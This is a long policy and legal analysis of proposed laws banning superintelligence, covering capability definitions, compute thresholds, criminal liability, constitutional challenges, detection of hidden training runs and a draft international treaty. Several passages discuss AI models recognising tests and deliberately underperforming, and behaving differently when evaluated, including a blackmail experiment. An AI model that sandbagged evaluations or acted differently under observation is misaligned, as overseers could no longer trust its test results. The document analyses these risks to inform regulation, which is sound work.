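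"Most domains" is clearer than "a broad range", because it presumably means more than half. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a domain. Is mathematics one domain, or are algebra and geometry two? According to Stan, the bill itself refers to most domains "or tasks", which could give a different result. Suppose that there are ten domains with the same number of tasks in each. A system beats people at 51% of the tasks in six domains and at none in the other four. It could be said to win in most domains, but it wins at only

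0.6 × 51% ≈ 31%

of the tasks. Since the bill joins the two tests with "or", a prosecutor could choose whichever one the system met.

The change also doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform. A chatbot that knows more law than the average adult exceeds human performance in one sense, even if a good barrister would still outperform it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much higher bar by requiring that the AI be smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under that definition, a maker could argue that an otherwise formidable system was legal because it had one weakness, such as a poor memory.

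### Would GPT-6 Astra be illegal?

Astra, which OpenAI's president thought might qualify as AGI, is a good test of both versions.

Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems from FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best AI score was about 5% when the benchmark appeared in July 2025, and hardly any human could come close to Astra's score.

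The results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, are harder to interpret. People can solve all of the puzzles, so even a perfect score would show only that a model had matched them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The same model on the same day was therefore either clearly below human level or about equal to it, depending on the software.

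Astra still cannot do a researcher's job unsupervised. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that, at OpenAI, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it was.

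Under the 3 September wording, a prosecutor would have a reasonable case against OpenAI. Astra at least matches people in mathematics and in much of programming and writing, which is arguably a broad range. The phrase about easy modification would strengthen the case, because changing the surrounding software alone raised Astra's puzzle score by 37 percentage points.

Under the wording of 23 September, whether Astra is legal depends on which humans it is compared with. Astra probably beats a randomly chosen adult in most subjects that an exam can test, but it does not seem to beat the best specialists in most of their fields, since it still needs help with a day's work. The new wording is better because it makes the comparison with specialists more natural, and that comparison is closer to what the sponsors say they want to ban. But the wording does not require it, so OpenAI's lawyers could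 not have told the company with confidence that Astra was legal.

Leaving out easily modified systems also creates a loophole. A company could release a model just below the threshold and let customers add the software that raises it above. The drafters would do better to restore the phrase and limit it to changes of a stated size, such as those a competent programmer could make in a month for under $100,000.

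### Wang's warning and a claimed proof

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", Common Dreams reported. He warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, or of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang runs a laboratory that is trying to build such systems, so his warning is evidence that insiders take the prospect seriously. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein disagreed, saying there was no risk that superintelligence was coming. Wang's description doesn't help a court much, because he was describing future models and nobody has a unit of intelligence for checking whether a machine is 1,000 times smarter than a person.

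Common Dreams took Wang to be reacting to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, concerns a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Common Dreams described the proof as unverified, so it should not yet count as evidence of what AI can do. Mathematicians have found mistakes in many earlier attempts.

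If experts confirm the proof, it will be very strong evidence of ability in mathematics, but that is only one domain. A court would also have to ask how much of the work was Alpöge's, because the bill compares the abilities of a system alone, not of a system working with a professional mathematician.

The time needed to check the proof is also a problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but normally waits at least two years after publication before awarding the prize, to see whether other mathematicians accept the proof. Mathematicians agree on what a proof is, and a computer can check one written in a suitable formal language. Experts don't agree on what being better than people at military strategy or politics means, so a court should expect those questions to take longer and end in less agreement.

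### The compute line

A threshold for training compute has none of these problems. The developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data, and can work out the total before the run begins. Take a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words in its data. The usual estimate is

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations,

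which is 10% below the bill's line of 10^25. Two trillion more tokens would put it just over. The model would hardly be any more dangerous, but the developer would know exactly where it stood.

The line ages quickly, however. At the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the ability that now takes 10^25 operations will in three years take

10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23.

In practice, a good AI chip from 2023 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A thousand of them would need around 290 days for a run of 10^25 operations and 11 days for one of 3.7 × 10^23. Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 would also cover universities and small companies, most of which do nothing dangerous.

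The present threshold of 10^25 operations already covers many ordinary products. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above it by June 2025, and companies have released many more since. None of them was a superintelligence, so the threshold is useless as a definition of the forbidden system. The American bill sensibly uses it only for the pause and for deciding who needs a charter.

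Developers can also make a system more capable in ways that a count of training computation would miss. They can give a finished model more time to reason about each question, train a small model on the answers of a large one, or improve somebody else's model. California's law closes part of this gap by adding the computation for later training to the original total. But the reasoning that a model does after its release is not training, and a system made of many cooperating models might contain none above the threshold.

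Banning new data centres would be even cruder. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls such a ban a "blunt regulation of an ASI precursor" and argues it would constrain only one part of the supply chain. The group wants the law to prohibit superintelligence itself and deal with its precursors separately.

### Precursors that already exist

The lawyer prefers banning particular precursors, and the American bill does something like this. A tester can look for each precursor that Roll Call lists, such as the ability to deceive humans, without deciding how intelligent the system is overall.

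Some current systems may already have the forbidden capabilities. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes this complaint, and the sponsors' own press release gives it considerable support. In the release, the sponsors state that AI models can hack into computers, create "never-before-seen viruses" and automate research to build smarter AI. If that is accurate, Casar's promised halt to AI that develops new AI would apply to something companies already have.

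The sponsors could reply that they intend this, since they think existing models are dangerous enough to pause. That position is coherent, but a pause on existing models is a different law from a ban on superintelligence. It needs a different justification, because the forecasts of extinction mostly concern systems far beyond today's.

Degree also matters, because a chatbot that bluffs in poker deceives a human, and a program that rewrites its own settings file modifies its functions in some sense. A useful rule would have to specify how much deception, about what, and under which conditions. ControlAI's British draft tries to deal with degree by counting only a "material" improvement in a listed skill, meaning one that somebody with expertise in testing AI would consider a "meaningful increase" on the evidence reasonably available at the time.

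Regulations could set thresholds and test methods, but the results would not be conclusive, so a developer could pass every official test and still face an expert witness who thought the improvement was meaningful. This makes it harder to cheat by training a model only to pass the official tests. But honest developers would also find it harder to know what is legal, which is a serious fault in an offence that can carry a life sentence.

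A precursor skill has to be a sign that superintelligence is close, so anyone adding one to the draft's list has to guess how such a system will come about. Hacking, which is already on the list, is at least a reasonable guess after the attack on Hugging Face.

### What a usable test would need

A regulator writing a test that could support a prison sentence would have to settle in advance the questions that the bills leave open. It would publish a list of domains and state how many of them count as "most". It would also specify which humans the system is compared with, for example experienced professionals in each field with the same tools and a week to work. If the test referred only to human performance, the prosecution could choose the average adult for comparison and the defence could choose a Nobel Prize winner.

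The conditions of the test matter as much as the questions. Astra's two puzzle scores show that testers should use the best surrounding software available, because a thief or a customer would. They would also need access to the model without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so testers would have to look for deliberate underperformance. No existing method can rule it out, so a low score would not prove that a system was safe.

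Even a good test has a margin of error. On a test of 43 problems, such as the corrected FrontierMath set, 41 correct answers give 95.3% and 40 give 93.0%. If the legal limit were 95%, a developer's freedom could depend on one problem. That problem might itself be wrong, since Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42% of all its problems. A criminal test would need far more questions, kept secret until it was run, and the defence's experts would need to be able to repeat it.

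Testing would also have to happen early enough to matter, so developers would have to pause at fixed points during training, test the unfinished model and get permission to continue. Training compute is a good basis for deciding who has to pause and when, because everyone can calculate it in advance.

A developer who crossed a compute threshold would have to submit to testing, and one whose model scored too high would be ordered to stop, but neither should be a criminal for that alone. The crime would be training without permission, hiding test results or ignoring the order, and a jury could judge any of those without measuring the machine's intelligence.

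## What a prosecutor would have to prove, and what courts could strike down

Suppose Congress has passed the American bill as Sanders and Casar introduced it, and a chartered company trains a model for 100 days. On day 80, the unfinished model begins to outperform human specialists in most of the fields on the government's list. Training continues through day 100, and the new department's testers then discover the model's abilities. Everyone accepts the test result, so the trial is about the people involved, four of whom prosecutors investigate.

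| Suspect | Part in the project | What the suspect knew on day 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Approved the run and could end it | The safety team's report that the model was below the legal limit, and an email from the research head doubting the report |
| Research head | Ran the training and could pause it for a day | Her own tests, which put the model above specialists in 11 of 20 fields |
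| Junior engineer | Kept the computers working | Office rumours and a chart of rising scores |
| Investor | Put in $2 billion and pressed for an early release, but had no seat on the board | Nothing about the tests |

No American court has tried anyone under a law like this. The closest rulings involve things like rats in a warehouse and an altered rifle, so we can only predict how even the settled ones would apply to these four people.

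### The act and the state of mind

Prosecutors would have to show that someone developed, deployed, acquired or distributed a superintelligence. Merely keeping one does not seem to be forbidden. If the company had learned the truth only on day 101, told the department and left the file alone, it would probably have committed no new crime.

The training itself is harder to judge, because criminal law generally requires the guilty act and the guilty state of mind to coincide. What the executives learned after day 100 can't make them reckless before it. But they could have been reckless from the first day if they already knew the run might go over the limit.

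The bill is less clear than it should be about what state of mind a prosecutor must prove. Tom's Guide describes prison terms for "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law", and a lawyer could argue that "recklessly" applies only to the unaffiliated individuals. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar doesn't mention a state of mind.

Courts would probably require prosecutors to prove a culpable mental state for every defendant. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned a rifle that somebody had altered to fire automatically, and he said it had never done so for him. The statute did not mention what an owner had to know. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun, partly because the crime carried up to ten years in prison. A model's forbidden ability can be just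 as hard to see from outside, and the proposed penalty is twice as long.

Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge, but the prosecutor must still prove what the defendant actually thought. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages, the Supreme Court defined recklessness much as the Model Penal Code does, as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under that definition, a jury should acquit a chief executive who was too busy to think about the limit.

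### Relying on the safety team

The chief executive's best defence is that he believed the safety team. Honest reliance on a competent test is good evidence against recklessness, even if the test was wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the test misses a danger.

Suppose the company's planners had put the chance of crossing the limit at 30%, and that the safety team's tests catch 80% of the models that cross it and never raise a false alarm. After a pass, the remaining chance is

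0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 8%.

If the model recognises the tests and deliberately does badly, so that they catch only 40%, the remaining chance is

0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70) ≈ 20%.

The law does not specify whether a risk of 8% or 20% is "substantial", and a jury would probably take the size of the possible harm into account. Prosecutors would also ask whether the chief executive knew that models can behave differently in tests, as Claude did in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. By 2026, the head of an AI company would find it hard to deny knowing this.

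The research head's email is more dangerous to him. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. The Supreme Court held that the company was wilfully blind, meaning it believed a fact was very likely true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. This was a civil case, but the Court took the rule from criminal law.

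If the chief executive kept the email from the safety team, or told the research head to stop testing, the team's report would probably protect him no better than the lawyer's opinion protected the fryer company. If he forwarded the email and the team sensibly explained to him why she was wrong, a conviction would be difficult. The case against him may depend on what he did in the day or two after he read the email.

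### The supermarket president

Prosecutors can sometimes convict a chief executive without proving his state of mind. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in Acme's Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him about it, and found more when they returned. Park said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. An officer can avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

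This "responsible corporate officer" doctrine comes from food and drug law, where a first offence is usually a misdemeanour but can still lead to jail. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran a company whose eggs had given thousands of people salmonella.

The chief executive in the AI case had all the authority he needed, so he fits *Park* well. But if the bill requires recklessness, his job title can't substitute for proof of it. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co.* (1991), a federal appeals court similarly overturned a company president's conviction because the jury could have relied on his position instead of proof that he knew about the illegal waste shipments.

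*Park* would better suit a lesser offence that carries a sentence of months, such as failing to send the department a worrying test result. Every chief executive would then have a personal reason to read the safety reports, but no one would go to prison for 20 years because a subordinate hid one.

### The research head, the engineer and the investor

The research head is the easiest of the four to prove reckless, because she had her own test results and continued training for 20 days. Her email would help her less than she might hope, since it shows that she saw the danger before carrying on. Her lawyers would argue that she was not a "decisionmaker", because only the chief executive could end the run. That argument might work if the statute left the word undefined. Prosecutors would probably offer her a lighter sentence to testify against the chief executive.

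The bill seems to spare ordinary staff, so prosecutors might instead charge a junior engineer under the general federal law on aiding a crime, which treats a helper like the main offender. But in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court required that a helper know about the crime in advance, so hearing office rumours would not be enough.

The engineer could also rely on *Gebardi v. United States* (1932), in which the Supreme Court held that when Congress deliberately leaves some participants in a crime unpunished, prosecutors can't charge them with conspiring to commit it. A federal appeals court used the same reasoning in *United States v. Hoskins* (2018) to limit charges against a British executive whom the foreign bribery law did not cover. To use this defense, the engineer would have to show that Congress meant to spare ordinary staff.

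Deleting training logs to obstruct a federal investigation is already punishable by up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum proposed for building superintelligence.

The investor is the least likely to be convicted, because wanting a product early is not a crime and he knew nothing about the tests. An investor who could veto training runs, or who asked the company not to tell him about test results, would be at much greater risk of conviction.

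Legal scholars disagree about how far criminal law should go. In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend argue that people who release a self-teaching machine can foresee that it might get out of control, so its unpredictability alone is no excuse. But because such machines are useful, the three scholars would punish only people who failed to take reasonable measures against the risk. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch are more willing to extend the law by creating new negligence crimes and designating a person to be responsible for a system.

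The American bill is narrower than either proposal in that it requires recklessness. It is also harsher, because a developer who took every reasonable measure but knew that a substantial risk remained could be guilty. The harsher rule seems defensible for a technology that might be impossible to correct after one failure, provided that the defendant actually knew of the risk.

### Convicting the company

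The company would be easier to convict than its executives. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held companies guilty of crimes that employees commit in the course of their jobs and for the company's benefit. The research head's recklessness might therefore be enough to convict the company, even if a jury acquitted the chief executive.

According to the sponsors' summary, the penalty would then be the "corporate death penalty". Under existing federal sentencing guidelines, courts are to take everything a company owns only if the company operated primarily for a criminal purpose or by criminal means. A company with millions of lawful customers would not meet that description. The bill would be fairer, and prosecutors would be more willing to use it, if a company could be dissolved only when its senior managers had been reckless.

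### Stopping the run on day 40

If inspectors instead arrive on day 40, when the model is still well below the limit, the developers have not yet developed a superintelligence, however careless they have been. The British draft covers reckless work even if no superintelligence results, but prosecutors under the American bill would have to rely on its penalties for attempts.

An attempt normally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. A company that was only careless about the limit has not attempted to cross it. If a company's leaders have announced that they are building superintelligence, the prosecutor has strong evidence of intention, and 40 days of training would surely be a substantial step. Courts also generally reject the excuse that the attempt could not have worked. An attempt might be easier to prove than the finished crime, because nobody would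 have to measure the machine.

Conspiracy has a similar limit. It requires an agreement to commit a crime. The general federal statute also requires at least one act to further it and sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison. People can agree to build a superintelligence, but it makes little sense to say they agreed to be reckless about it. Before day 80, then, the useful charges against a careless company would be breaking the terms of its charter or hiding test results.

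### A model from the internet

A programmer working at home downloads a free, legal model, improves it with extra training and software, and posts the result online. The improved model turns out to be over the legal limit. Under the bill, she has both developed and distributed a superintelligence, and she can be imprisoned as an "unaffiliated individual."

Her state of mind is her main defence. She has no testing laboratory, and if she honestly thought she was making a better coding assistant, a jury should acquit her. If users then tell her that the model is breaking into computers and she leaves it online, she is probably distributing it recklessly from that point. Taking it down would help her in court but would not recall the copies.

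The company that released the original model may be harder to prosecute. The sponsors' first wording included easily modified systems, so releasing the model would have counted as distributing a superintelligence. If the bill leaves such systems out, as the later press release does, prosecutors would have to show that the company helped the programmer commit her crime.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court held that companies did not aid a terrorist attack merely by offering the public a service that terrorists also used. A company that publishes a model for everyone would make the same argument. Its executives might then face less risk of prison than a hobbyist who made the last small improvement, although the company knew far more about the danger. The charter rules could correct this by making it a crime to release a large model without approval.

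### Vagueness

The Constitution does not let the government imprison people under a law so unclear that they can't tell what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered earlier crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime, estimate its danger, and decide whether that was enough. They disagreed about crimes such as Samuel Johnson's possession of a short-barrelled shotgun.

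The Court also said that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that ask a jury to judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. That supports the part of the bill about systems able to disempower humanity, because a jury would be judging a real model. It gives less support to the other part, which Stan summarises as covering performance "in most domains or tasks", because the jury would not know which tasks to count or which humans to compare the model with.

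A court would probably try to save those words by reading them narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the case of Enron's former head, when it limited a vague fraud law to bribes and kickbacks. A narrow reading might cover a model that outperforms specialists in nearly every field, but not a disputed case like Astra. The company in the invented prosecution would have a weak argument that the law is vague, because it had the government's list of 20 fields before it started.

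The compute threshold is clear enough to survive a vagueness challenge. Precedent also supports letting an official adjust it every year, though critics might object that only Congress can create federal crimes. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances because Congress had set standards for doing so.

### Code, models and research as speech

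Some judges have treated computer code as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program in the 1990s, and the government told him he needed an arms export licence to publish it. A panel of federal appeal judges ruled for him by two to one in 1999. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding, and the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

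The government can sometimes restrict code that is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. A ban on superintelligence also targets what a program does. Its defenders can add that nobody writes or reads a model's billions of parameters to communicate an idea.

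A separate dispute is whether a model's answers are speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that these answers often deserve protection, largely because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

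In 1979 Judge Robert Warren blocked *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its writer said he had used only public sources. Warren reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Others then published similar information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared. No higher court ruled on the question, so the decision is weak authority, but it shows that a judge who fears a catastrophe may accept a restriction that courts would normally reject.

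The Supreme Court showed similar deference in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), where it unanimously upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices accepted Congress's prediction of a threat to national security without requiring proof that the harm had already occurred.

A ban on training or releasing a superintelligence would therefore probably survive a court challenge. A law that punished scientists for publishing papers about training methods would be at serious risk of being struck down, because a paper communicates ideas to people. The bill would be safest if it prohibited building, operating and distributing systems and expressly exempted publications.

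### Models that already exist

The complaint in Reason that the bill would criminalise today's AI is stronger as a policy objection than as a constitutional argument. Congress may not punish an act that was legal when somebody did it, so nobody could go to prison for training a model before the law took effect.

A company that still offered a forbidden model to customers the day after the law began could be guilty of deploying it, even if it had built the model before then. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925). It upheld the seizure of alcohol that a Georgia man had legally bought before the state banned possessing it, because the law punished his continued possession rather than the purchase.

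The strict version of the ban on precursors that Roll Call describes could cover products already on sale. Allowing perhaps 90 days to withdraw them would keep thousands of businesses from becoming suspects as soon as the ban took effect.

### Seizing a model without paying for it

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. But owners usually lose such claims when the government bans something as dangerous. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the state's prohibition of beer had cut the value of a brewery from $10,000 to at most $2,500. The Supreme Court held that the state owed the brewer nothing.

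A company's claim to compensation would depend partly on what the government does with its model. If the government deletes a superintelligence, *Mugler* is a close match. If it gives a lawful model to the army, the company could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over.

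After a conviction, forfeiture is a punishment, and the owner's best argument is that it is excessive. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in undeclared cash. The Supreme Court held in 1998 that taking all of it was grossly disproportionate to the crime. The same argument would be weak for a company convicted of recklessly building a superintelligence, but it could help one that lost a data centre because it filed a report late. The Court has not decided whether the protection against excessive forfeiture covers companies.

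The investor might lose $2 billion without having done anything wrong. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court let a state confiscate a couple's car because the husband had sex with a prostitute in it, even though his wife, who owned half the car, didn't know. An investor who owns shares in a company has an even weaker claim to its computers than the wife had to the car.

### The same case in London

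British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they must interpret a law in a way that is compatible with human rights if they can. If they can't, the higher courts may declare the law incompatible, but it stays in force. In 2004 the House of Lords made such a declaration about a law that allowed foreign terrorism suspects to be held without trial. Parliament replaced the law the following year, though it had no legal duty to do so.

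However, judges can quash ministers' regulations, and ControlAI's draft leaves much of its detail to regulations, including the list of required precautions. A company could successfully challenge that list if it were badly made. Parliament could then restore the list by statute. In 2010, it used a statute to restore orders freezing terrorism suspects' assets within about two weeks of the Supreme Court quashing them.

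The chief executive would be easier to convict under the British draft. English courts once treated people as reckless if they gave no thought to an obvious risk. The House of Lords abandoned that rule in *R v G* (2003), a case in which two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage without realising the fire would spread. The draft would restore something close to the old rule by punishing a failure to give a risk "due consideration". It also requires the court to consider any failure to act on warnings or test results, which closely matches how he handled the email.

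The junior engineer would be worse off too, because the draft covers everyone who takes part and makes them show that they could not reasonably have known. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case with a possible life sentence, most of the judges thought that making a defendant prove his ignorance would conflict with the presumption of innocence. They preferred to read the law as requiring him only to offer some evidence of his ignorance, which the prosecution then had to disprove. The engineer's lawyers would ask for the same reading, and with a life sentence possible they would probably get it.

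## Finding hidden projects and stopping makers in other countries

The prosecutors in the invented case had an easy start because the company held a charter and the government knew about its training run. A maker who feared 20 years in prison might work in secret, or in a country that never passed the law. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

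### Signs of a large training run

AI chips come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Investigators could therefore use sales records to identify the buyer of almost every large batch, but the records are much less useful once the chips are resold. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody was keeping a good count.

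Large data centres also need a lot of electricity. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that came out in 2022, draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with the rest of the server and the cooling. A hundred thousand of them use about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can photograph the building. A thousand use 1.4 megawatts, which would not be unusual for a factory. Investigators also can't tell from power use whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

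Inspectors inside the building can learn more by comparing the chips with a register, installing cameras and rerunning part of a declared job to check that it gives the declared result. But they can only visit places they know about. Chips that report their own location and use would help, but according to a study that Scher and colleagues cite, they would take two to five years to develop if they have to work in a country whose government might secretly tamper with them.

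Companies that rent out computing power know who their customers are and how much each one uses, so ControlAI's British draft would make some of these companies keep records. But they may not know what a job is for, and when a job runs on several companies' machines, each company sees only its own part. A maker with its own data centre has no such company to report it.

Employees usually know what a project is for. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. By then the programme had been running for years, so a police state can keep even a huge project fairly secret. A company in California would find that much harder, because its engineers can talk to journalists or take jobs with rivals.

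### Small clusters, scattered training and better methods

All these methods work best on big projects. The table shows how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find groups of chips of different sizes. The training times use their assumption that each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, which they call optimistic. A more cautious rate would make all the training times about two and a half times longer.

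| H100 chips | How hard they are to find | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 3 years |
| 16 | Likely to be difficult | 2 years | 20 years |

A thousand chips, which cost about $31 million in 2025, could reach the American bill's threshold in four months, and the project might go unnoticed. Many ordinary products are already above that threshold, which makes this less alarming. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips about 32 years. If superintelligence needs that much computation, a hidden project would have to use so many chips that it could be found.

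Training spread over many sites would be harder to detect, since no single building would look important. The MIRI draft treaty addresses this legally by counting chips as one cluster if they work together on a job, wherever they are, but investigators would still have to discover the connection. Slow connections between distant sites make such training less efficient today, but research could change that.

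Research that needs little computation is the biggest gap in detection. Better methods steadily reduce the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability, with occasional sudden drops. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Somebody working on the next such idea needs a few colleagues and ordinary computers, and their work would not show up in satellite images or sales records. An entirely different kind of AI might never need a large data centre.

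### MIRI's draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The later MIRI draft is much more detailed. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council, which could take new measures only by consensus. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

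| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Free, without approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Code and data submitted beforehand; approved methods only; written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars |
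| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Owning more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in declared, monitored buildings |

The limit of 10^24 is a tenth of the American bill's threshold, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it below the state of the art to leave a margin for better methods. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a better general one.

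Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, bring them into declared buildings and give the coalition a list. The country would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Private owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a bigger data centre and use them remotely.

The coalition would also restrict research into better general training methods, training outside monitored sites and more efficient AI chips. If it classed a topic as prohibited, nobody could fund, teach or publish work on it. Medical, climate and other specialised research could continue. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them and track where they work. But tens of millions of people may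 have basic technical knowledge of AI, and the next important idea could come from one of them. American courts might also strike down the ban on publishing.

If a member suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 a year. A serious flaw in the draft is that the executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could veto one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Even so, no country asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, probably because publicly accusing another government could damage relations and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser.

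A government suspected of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then require more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could take "protective actions", which include military attacks on AI hardware. That member would need credible evidence, and would have to limit civilian harm and state publicly what would make it stop. Countries that never joined could also be targets. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

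The draft also presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is meant to produce superintelligence. This helps inspectors, who can count operations more easily than they can establish intent. But the rule is dangerous when combined with military force, because a government that trained an oversized weather model without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. ControlAI's alternative is a conditional agreement, whose limits bind a state only once certain other states have accepted them too, so the first to sign doesn't have to fall behind while it waits. The choice of states matters a lot. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can take effect only after 44 named states ratify it, and it still hadn't taken effect in 2025. An AI agreement might do better if it named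 only the few countries that have leading AI companies or make the chips. It would still need a way to deal with a country that refused to join.

### Bombing a data centre

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most notorious proposal in a March 2023 *Time* article, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. If a country that had not joined the halt was building a large computing cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted them to put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs.

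His ranking follows from how sure he is of disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill eight billion people and a nuclear war two billion, and that an air strike has a 50% chance of preventing the first disaster altogether. If r is the chance that the project would end in catastrophe, the strike lowers the expected number of deaths only if the chance that it starts a nuclear war is less than

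0.50 × r × 8/2 = 2r.

For someone who thinks r is 95%, this limit is above 100%, so the strike looks worthwhile even if nuclear war is sure to follow. At 5% the limit is 10%, and at 0.3% it is 0.6%. A government that used such figures to decide to bomb a nuclear-armed rival would be risking billions of lives based on estimates that differ among experts by more than a factor of ten.

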